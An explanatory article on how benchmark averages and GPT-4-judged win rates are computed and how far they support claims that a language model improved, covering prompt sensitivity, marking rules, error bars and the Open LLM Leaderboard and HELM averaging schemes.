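# Benchmark averages and GPT-4-judged win rates as evidence that a language model has improved

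## How the two numbers are computed and what a claimed gain asserts

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, choosing each from the probabilities it computes for the possible next tokens. Researchers often cite two numbers in papers and model releases as evidence that a change improved a model. A benchmark average combines the model's scores on several fixed tests. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a second language model, the judge, picks the new model's answer over another model's. For years the judge was usually GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

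Language models have become far more capable since then, and no choice of scoring rule would hide it. The two numbers are harder to read when the gap is small and the models are close relatives, as in this invented abstract:

> We introduce a new way to train language models on human preferences. It raises a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks by 2 points, and the model reaches a 55% win rate with GPT-4 as judge.

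Published claims are often about the size of a two-point gain or a 55% win rate. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.97 points over 11 benchmarks. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports GPT-4 win rates between 49% and 59% for one model, averaged over three datasets. To interpret such numbers, a reader needs to know which benchmarks were used and what the model's answers were compared against.

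### Scoring a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring answers. In the simplest case, each item has one correct answer, the model scores 1 or 0 on it, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% rely at least partly on exact matching, where an answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the stored one.

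An evaluation harness is the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores its answers. It often puts a few solved examples before each question to show the model the format. This is called few-shot prompting, and "5-shot" means five examples. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, a public ranking that ran until June 2024, used 25 examples for ARC (grade-school science questions) and 5 for MMLU (57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law). TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was officially 0-shot, but the harness put six question-and-answer pairs before every question.

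For multiple-choice items there are two ways to find out which option the model "chose". One is to compare probabilities. The harness appends each option to the question and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens:

log P(option | question) = Σ log p(token | question and the option's earlier tokens)

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer, and the model generates no text. Since every extra token lowers the total, this rule favours short options. If a wrong one-token option scores −1.2 and the correct four-token option scores −2.4, the rule picks the wrong one. Dividing each total by the option's length in tokens gives −1.2 and −0.6, so the correct option wins.

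The other way is to let the model write and then search its text for an answer, typically with a pattern that matches something like "The answer is B". This is closer to how people use models, but the pattern can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) warns that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, it is hard to tell a wrong answer from a badly formatted one. Comparing probabilities avoids that problem and, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out, works even for models not trained to follow instructions. However, it does not let the model reason in writing before it answers.

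Evaluators sometimes cannot score every model the same way. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark with three options per question, uses length-normalised probabilities for models with public weights. It uses generated text for closed models because their probabilities are unavailable.

Such details can change a model's score by more than 20 points. Biderman and colleagues ran several models twice on the harder part of ARC. In one run, the prompt held only the question, and the harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the other, the prompt also listed the options, and the harness compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the full texts and 72.4% with the letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about what guessing would give. The gap between the two models grew from 12 points to 46, though neither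 model had changed.

The plain benchmark average is the sum of the benchmark scores divided by the number of benchmarks. A gain of 2 points over eight benchmarks means that the eight scores rose by a total of 16 percentage points. Each score might have risen by 2, or one might have risen by 16 and the rest not at all. In the GAW-PO results, the average over 11 benchmarks was 0.97 points higher than with the older method, but hardly any of the individual scores changed by about that amount. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accounted for 7.78 of the 10.73 points gained in total. The mean gain over the other nine was about 0.33 points, and on one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, the new method scored 3.50 points lower.

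### Win rates and ratings

A request such as "write a short apology to a customer" has no stored answer to check against, so researchers give the same prompt to two models and compare their answers. A program combines the prompt and both answers with a fixed instruction to pick the better answer and reply in a set format. It sends this text to the judge, records the verdict, and moves on to the next prompt.

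*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) scores each verdict from 2 (a clear win) through 0 (a tie) to −2 (a clear loss). To compute the win rate, it counts every win as 1, every tie as 0.5 and every loss as 0, then averages over all prompts, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. On 1,000 prompts, 550 wins and 450 losses give a win rate of 55%, as do 100 wins and 900 ties.

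A win rate also can't be interpreted without knowing the opponent. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) reasonably present 21.1% as a success in *LSC-DPO*, because the opponent on AlpacaEval 2 is a much stronger fixed reference model, against which the older method won 17.7%. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence*, the opponent is the model as it stood before preference training. In one comparison, the new method wins 56.3% on average across three datasets (51.9%, 52.8% and 64.3%), while the older method, trained on human labels, wins 53.1% against the same opponent. The gain over existing practice is therefore about 3 points, although the new method's lead over an even split is about 6.

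With two models, one win rate is enough. Thirty models form 435 pairs, and readers want a single ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength and assumes that the gap between two strengths fixes the chance of winning. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning. If A beats B 55% of the time, the gap between their strengths is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20. If B also beats C 55% of the time, the gaps add up to 0.40, and the formula predicts that A beats C about 60% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

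*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to votes from a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. It finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, with one model's strength set to zero because only the differences between strengths matter. The site previously used Elo ratings, which come from chess, but the team switched because Bradley-Terry strengths are better for statistical estimation. Leaderboards often rescale the strengths to an Elo-like scale, a step that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

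The formula rates all models on a single scale of strength, but judges' verdicts do not always fit one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite work in which model A loses to the reference model, the reference model loses to model B, and A still does not lose to B. No set of strengths can reproduce all three verdicts.

### Where small gains come from

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The resulting model can continue a text but answers questions unreliably. Developers then train it further, which is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely. For instance, Qu and colleagues fine-tune a model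 on one public collection of conversations, then run preference optimization on another.

Most of the disputed gains come from this stage, partly because it needs little enough computing for many groups to try. One training run in the GAW-PO experiments takes about 40 hours on a single GPU. The standard method at this stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, while a setting called β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. GAW-PO is DPO with a lighter penalty on tokens in the worse answer that also seem useful for the better one. Dutulescu and colleagues compare eight such methods. The starting model averages 39.86 and the eight methods average between 40.29 and 41.99, so the comparison depends heavily on whether differences of about two points or less can be trusted.

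### What a higher score can support

Trust in either number depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a measurement repeats when someone takes it again. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* sets a demanding version of this standard for school tests, which should give students of the same ability the same results whichever items each student gets. Validity is how far the measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. A judge that always picks the longer answer would produce a perfectly repeatable win rate, but it would be a poor measure of quality.

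Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so the evidence that a benchmark measures it has to be indirect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes one check from psychology, which is to see whether several tests of the same ability agree. The four mathematics benchmarks in the GAW-PO comparison agree only in part, since scores rose on two and fell on two. Only the change on MATH, a rise of 1.66 points, is clearly larger than the spread between repeated runs.

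The word "improves" in the invented abstract could stand for any of three claims:

1. The new model did better on these items under these settings.
2. It would also do better on similar items.
3. The new method caused a general improvement.

The claim about these items needs the least evidence. The scores nearly establish it if the evaluators ran both models the same way and often enough to average out the randomness in the answers. Dutulescu and colleagues ran each evaluation three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

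Similar items bring in a further source of chance, because the benchmark could have contained other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance from the score it would get on the whole pool, is

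√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 66% to 74%. A gain of 2 points on one such test is no larger than the standard error of a single score. Averaging over eight independent tests of this kind reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points. Judging whether one model really beats another requires a paired test of the difference between them, which compares their answers question by question.

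The same formula works for a win rate. A 55% win rate on 500 prompts with no ties gives an interval of about 50.6% to 59.4%, which barely excludes an even match. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a study needs 617 comparisons, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 55% preference.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss several at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models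 in the ranking were not statistically significant.

Rerunning a benchmark does not show how a model would do on similar questions. Miller considers a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 100 percent. Two thirds of the variance in a single-run score then comes from randomness in the model's answers, which reruns can remove. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, which reruns don't change. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accordingly separates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions too. NIST's summary, *New Report*, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark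 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The standard error of a benchmark score doesn't account for differences between the benchmark's questions and others that seem similar. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on AIME predicts little about performance on the same kind of problem with large numbers.

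The causal claim also needs a fair comparison with the older method. Dutulescu and colleagues do much of what this requires by starting every method from the same model and training for one epoch on the same preference data, about 209,000 pairs. But their headline gain of 0.97 points compares both methods at β = 0.1, while DPO does best near 0.02, so some of the gap might reflect a poor setting for DPO. They checked this by running both methods at seven values of β, and the new method's best average beat DPO's best. They also replaced their computed token weights with random or uniform ones of the same mean and got worse results, which is evidence that the choice of tokens matters, not just the lighter penalty. These checks support the method much better than the 0.97-point gain does. They still rest on one 7-billion-parameter starting model and one preference dataset, so the claim that the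 improvement is "general" has the least support.

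## MMLU in 2023: one test, three programs, different scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU has 14,042 questions with four options each. The largest model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.4% in the paper and 48.8% with the leaderboard's evaluation harness.

The gap affected the ranking too. In a thread titled *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user argued that Falcon-40B was ahead of LLaMA mainly because of how the harness scored MMLU. Another user blamed the way the harness split the question and answer into tokens, and estimated that a fix would raise LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. The leaderboard's staff then ran eight models through three programs meant to compute MMLU scores, and Hugging Face reported the results in *What's going on with the Open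 LLM Leaderboard?*

### Three ways to mark one question

The three programs used nearly the same prompts. In the original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, the prompt began with a line naming the subject, followed by the question, the options A to D and the word "Answer:". HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, added "Question:" before the question. The harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, left out the subject line and added "Question:" and "Choices:". All three programs showed the model five solved examples first.

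The marking rules differed more:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and ignored every other token.
- HELM let the model write its answer and gave a point only if it wrote the correct letter.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text of the option.

One of the questions asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer is A, that it damaged support for the US economic model. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives a probability of 30% to the word "The", 25% to A, 20% to B, 10% to C and 5% to D. (These numbers are invented.) The original code marks the model right, because A is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong, because the model writes "The". The harness needs the probability of the rest of each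 option as well:

| Option | Log-probability of the letter | Log-probability of the rest | Total | Tokens | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −1.39 | −22.00 | −23.39 | 14 | −1.67 |
| B | −1.61 | −24.00 | −25.61 | 13 | −1.97 |
| C | −2.30 | −19.00 | −21.30 | 12 | −1.78 |
| D | −3.00 | −14.00 | −17.00 | 10 | −1.70 |

D has the highest total, largely because it is the shortest option, so the harness marks the model wrong. If the harness divided each total by the option's length, A would narrowly score highest, even though the model's probabilities would be the same.

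In practice, the original code and HELM gave similar scores, probably because the five solved examples led most models to answer with a letter. Hugging Face published these scores, in percent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
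| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B was third with the original code and first with the harness. Falcon-7B rose from last place to fifth, just ahead of LLaMA-7B. The harness halved the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points to 19. With the original code, the three weakest models scored about as well as guessing. They did better when the program compared full answers, perhaps because they hadn't learned to connect a letter with its option. Biderman and colleagues saw GPT-NeoX-20B change in the same direction on ARC.

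The prompt and the marking rule changed together, so these scores can't show how much each contributed to the differences. A later experiment, described below, suggests that the marking rule contributed more.

Volunteers rewrote the harness's version of MMLU to match the original code, and the leaderboard's staff reran the models. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) still could not get the leaderboard's MMLU figure from the harness's output. The staff explained that they averaged the subject scores in a separate step.

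Scores from before and after a correction like this also can't be compared. When *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repaired a test of office tasks for AI agents, the same GPT-4 model's score rose from 49% to 57%.

### One harness for everyone

Model developers also ran MMLU in their own ways. Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%, but Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning before answering, while GPT-4 used ordinary 5-shot prompting. With 5-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's score. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give this as one reason for running every model through the same program.

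The HELM team tested 25 models on all 57 subjects, with the same five examples per subject, and counted only the letter that the model wrote. For 18 of the models, the result was within 2 points of the developer's figure. The eight closed models all scored lower than their developers had reported, Claude 2.1 by 5.0 points and GPT-4 by 4.0. Claude 2.1 was 5.1 points ahead of Qwen1.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in the developers' figures but 0.9 points behind it on HELM.

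Mai and Liang could not use quite the same prompt for every model, so the different scores do not necessarily mean that the developers inflated theirs. For Claude 2, Anthropic's interface accepted only prompts written as a dialogue. Claude 3 at first answered in full sentences, which HELM could not match to a letter and would have marked wrong even when the answer was correct. Mai and Liang therefore added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

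This matters for claims about post-training, which often changes how a model phrases its answers. If a new method trains a model to reply with a bare letter, the model's score can rise under a rule that accepts only a letter, even though it picks the correct option no more often than before. Running the old and new models through the same harness would not reveal that the gain came from the answer format.

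### Changing the format, the options and the wording

A shared harness still uses a single prompt, which someone chose more or less arbitrarily. In 2023 and 2024, several groups measured how much the choice of prompt affected the scores of the models of the time.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording of prompts and varied only the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, so that "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". For each of 53 classification tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4. Because the spread compares two extremes, it overstates the effect of switching between two typical formats.

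Their comparisons between models matter more here. When one model beat another by at least 2 points with one prompt format, they calculated how often a second format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points. For LLaMA-2-13B and the much larger LLaMA-2-70B, this happened 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. An ordinary significance test therefore doesn't protect against this problem, because it accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt.

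In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models on MMLU. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every question. Llama2-7b scored 41.8% on the normal test, 66.4% when the answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D. The model evidently favoured A. The much stronger Yi-34b varied less, from 66.2% to 78.1%.

They also compared three marking rules. The first shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities of their letters, as the original MMLU code does. The second also shows all the options, but compares the probabilities of their texts, adjusted for length. The third shows one option at a time and compares the probabilities of those texts. Across all their changes, models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Yi-6b fell from third to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the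 letters, or when the model saw one option at a time.

Removing the subject line from the prompt, or replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", left the ranking almost unchanged. The missing subject line was one of the few differences between the harness's prompt and the original in 2023, so the marking rule is the more likely cause of LLaMA's lost 15 points, perhaps together with the tokenization problem.

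In the widest of these early experiments, *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left about 175 to 240 paraphrases per task. They tested up to 16 open models on these. In 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two valid paraphrases that ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders. On a task that asks for a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

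Some of this variation is noise. Each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points, and searching thousands of pairs will turn up some large differences by chance. But noise of that size can't explain a 46-point change, and scores differed significantly between paraphrases in 21 of the 25 tasks.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious objection in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They suspected that the models often answered correctly with every prompt, but that the marking rules counted some of those answers as wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and marked most of the answers twice, once by the usual method of comparing probabilities or matching text, and once by having a judge model decide whether each answer meant the same as the stored answer.

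Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when scored with the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The two methods were about equally stable on MATH, where the usual method already recognised equivalent expressions, so careful marking by rule can work as well as a judge.

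This explains much of the earlier results, since Sclar and colleagues mostly compared probabilities and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for many tasks. It doesn't explain all of them. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of the questions had answers that were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. The changes on the other questions largely cancelled out in the average.

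Comparing probabilities is also sensitive to wording in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Allowing paraphrases of the correct option but not of the wrong ones raised scores by 5 to 9 points.

### What happens with stronger models

The best models are now far ahead of those in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, and some of the older models' weaknesses have almost disappeared. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. The three prompts were a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert and a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. In that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%,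 98.0% and 97.8%. Shuffling the options changed neither model's score by more than 0.1 points.

Scores this close to 100% have little room to change, but the weaker models' scores had plenty. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 56.7% to 57.5% after the shuffle, a difference well within the range expected from chance. But about 30% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in nearly equal numbers. Ku attributes these changes to randomness in the model's answers rather than to a preference for certain positions.

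Messier prompts still lower scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made several kinds of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop for each kind. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points on average, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9 and GPT-5's by 0.8. Typos, split words and similar errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, while paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look weaker than it is.

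A typo differs somewhat from an arbitrary template because it can make the question harder to read. Still, a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two nearly tied models.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports an average gap of 74.7 points between the highest and lowest accuracy across valid phrasings of the same problems, over eight models and three benchmarks. Like the spread in the 2023 experiments, this gap reflects only the extremes, so it is little help in estimating how far a score would move if an evaluator replaced one sensible prompt with another.

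The newest test measures consistency directly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and made three close variants of each. They ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a problem right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this score.

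The stricter score punishes rare errors heavily. Suppose a model answers three versions correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of the six. It is right in 23 of 24 runs, or 96%. For the fourth version, the chance that four runs drawn from the six avoid the one failure is

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The model therefore scores only 33% on that problem. This is also why small gaps grow so much. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

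If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all prompts and runs, its single-try score of 97.8% would imply a stricter score of 0.978^16, or about 70%. It actually scored 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and did much better on the other three.

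The variants change names, details or the layout of a picture, and sometimes the correct answer, since the test wasn't designed to isolate the effect of wording. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the error rates don't apply to everyday questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which text-only tests such as MMLU don't involve. The results show that a very high average can hide a few repeatable failures, but they give no reason to doubt that these models are far more capable than those of 2023.

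### Averaging over prompts

A shared harness makes scores comparable, because everyone's number comes from the same prompt, examples and marking rule. If the prompt is hard for every model, all the scores fall together, and the differences between them stay about the same. The trouble comes from prompts that suit one model better than another. A model's score on a given prompt can be split into three parts:

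score = the model's general level + the prompt's effect on all models + the prompt's effect on this model alone

Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same prompt removes the prompt's effect that is common to both models, but leaves the effect that differs between them. That difference can be large. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a prompt format worked for one model was only weakly correlated with how well it worked for another.

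Averaging over many prompts reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. If the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of s points, the average gap over k randomly chosen prompts has a standard deviation of about s/√k. With s = 3, a 2-point gain on one prompt could easily come from the choice of prompt. With nine prompts, the standard deviation falls to 1 point, and a 2-point average gain becomes fairly good evidence of improvement, provided there are also enough questions. Rerunning a single prompt with more seeds would not reduce this uncertainty.

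Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score over paraphrases of a prompt for developers who want to show that a model is better in general. Someone building an application with one fixed prompt may care more about the best score a model reaches on any prompt. On a rhyming task, for example, Vicuna-13B and Falcon-7B tied for the highest top score, 74%, but averaged only 15% and 17% over all paraphrases. The best score also needs checking on new questions, since the prompt may have scored highest by chance.

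Evaluators can estimate the average score across paraphrases without running the whole test with every paraphrase. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for each question, so one pass through the test sampled many prompts. They also found that leaving in the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the rankings, so evaluators can usually skip checking paraphrases by hand. The benchmarks' own instructions gave the OpenAI models higher scores than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases.

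A paper that claims a 2-point gain could therefore run the control model and the new model on the same set of prompts, then report the average gap and how much it varied. The marking rule would still need a separate check, because a rule that misses correct answers written as full sentences can miss them on every prompt.

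## The Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM: how the averaging rule changes the order

Even when all models are given the same tests and marked by the same rule, each model's scores still have to be combined into one number. Two well-known leaderboards have changed how they do this. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard averaged raw scores until June 2024, then averaged rescaled scores. HELM, the Stanford suite, ranked models by how many other models they beat, then switched to a plain average in 2025.

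### Rescaling against chance

The Open LLM Leaderboard's first average used raw scores. Its staff confirmed this when Abulaphia asked about the archived results in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that by mid-2024 models had reached the human baseline on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, that some may have been trained on test questions or close copies, and that several tests contained errors. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the evaluation harness cut answers off at a colon, which lowered wordy models' scores.

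The replacement had six harder tests and a new average. Before averaging, the leaderboard rescaled each score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Chance is the percentage a model would get by guessing, such as 25% with four options. A raw gain of 3 points counts as 3 points if chance is 0, 4 points if chance is 25%, and 6 points if chance is 50%. A two-option test has only 50 points between guessing and a perfect score, so each raw point covers twice as much of that range as it would if chance were 0.

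| Test | What it contains | Chance | A raw gain of 3 points counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas" | 0% | 3 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of school competitions | 0% | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions, mostly with ten options | 10% | 3.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 25% | 4 |
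| MuSR | Long puzzles in three subtests, with two, three or five options | 20% to 50% | 3.75 to 6 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks with varying numbers of options | varies | varies |

Rescaling therefore gives more weight to tests where random guessing scores higher. If all the tests had four options, every gap between models would grow by a third and the order would stay the same. When the tests have different chance scores, the order can change. Suppose model X scores 10 on a written test and 70 on a two-option test, while model Y scores 16 and 66. Y leads on the raw average, 41 to 40. After rescaling, X has 10 and 40, Y has 16 and 32, and X leads 25 to 24.

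For tests with subtests, the leaderboard rescales each subtest before averaging. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives an example in which a model scores 70, 40 and 60 on the three parts of MuSR. The rescaled scores are 40, 25 and 40, so the MuSR score is 35. Averaging first and then rescaling would give 33.9.

The leaderboard also sets any score below chance to 0, which can change the order by itself. To illustrate the new average, Hugging Face compares two models, here called P and Q. P scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while Q scores 10 and 40. P leads on the raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, P's 52 becomes 4 and Q's 40 becomes 0, so Q leads by 5 to 2. Without the cut-off at 0, Q's 40 would become −20, and Q would average −5 and stay behind P.

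The cut-off is reasonable, since a score of 40 on such a test probably means that the model guessed and was unlucky. However, it raises unlucky scores to 0 without lowering lucky ones. If a model guesses on 250 two-option questions, its score has a standard error of about 3.2 raw points, or 6.3 rescaled points. With the cut-off, its expected score is about 2.5 instead of 0. This affects MuSR in particular, because Hugging Face found that few models did better than guessing on it.

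Readers need to know whether a reported difference is in raw or rescaled points. Hugging Face noticed that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a rescaled score of 4.92 on GPQA, about 15 points below the 19.67 of the same model before post-training. The raw scores are 28.7% and 39.8%, a difference of 11 points. The scale also matters in the GAW-PO comparison, which reports raw averages and where the new method lost 3.50 points on GPQA. Rescaling that one test would increase the loss to 4.67 points and reduce the 0.97-point average gain over 11 benchmarks by about 0.1 points.

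### How much came from the new tests

Five of the top ten models on the old Open LLM Leaderboard, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, kept fairly stable positions on the new one. Hugging Face changed the tests and the scoring scale on the same day, so comparing the old and new rankings mixes the two effects. Ranking the same models on the same tests with raw and rescaled scores would isolate the effect of rescaling.

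Hugging Face plotted the average score on each new test, using both raw and rescaled scores. MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro looked hardest on raw scores, but GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro after rescaling, because guessing produces a higher raw score on GPQA, which has four options per question, than on MMLU-Pro, which has ten.

Other changes can only have come from the tests, because rescaling never reverses two models within a single test, although the cut-off can tie them. Some models with high scores on GSM8K scored almost 0 on MATH Level 5, while several models from the Chinese company 01.AI went from 0 on GSM8K to decent scores on MATH Level 5. The weights in the table above differ by at most a factor of two, so rescaling should mainly reorder models that are close together or that do well on very different tests.

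The new average was hard to recompute from the formula alone. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, schnell18 tried to recover the figures for Llama-2-7B and got 18.61 on MMLU-Pro, where the leaderboard showed 9.57. The user had set the chance score to 0, and setting it to 10% gives 9.57. On IFEval, the leaderboard showed 25.19, but the results file held only two accuracies: the model followed every instruction in 18.48% of prompts, and it followed 31.89% of individual instructions. Another reader guessed that the leaderboard averaged the two, which matches the displayed score.

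The 10% guessing baseline for MMLU-Pro was itself approximate. *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, by ekurtic, points out that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options, so guessing earns slightly more than 10%. The error affects every model's score in the same way and changes the test's weight in the average only slightly.

A later correction to the marking moved some models much further. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its program had rejected correct MATH answers over their format, much as some programs had on MMLU in 2023. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

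Rank is a poor measure of such changes because it depends on how crowded the list is. If 4,500 models were spread evenly over 45 points, a one-point change would move a model 100 places. On a list of 20 models, the same change might not move it at all.

Hugging Face retired the leaderboard the next month, as burtenshaw announced in a post on 14 March 2025. By then it had evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

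### HELM's mean win rate

HELM's early leaderboards mixed tests with different measures of success, which made a plain average hard to interpret, so the HELM team used the mean win rate instead. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models it outscores, and its mean win rate is the average over all tests. This method compares only test scores and doesn't involve a judge.

Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tests, and model B scores 60, 55 and 55. A has the higher mean, 63.3 to 56.7, but B scores higher on two of the three tests, so its mean win rate is 67% and A's is 33%.

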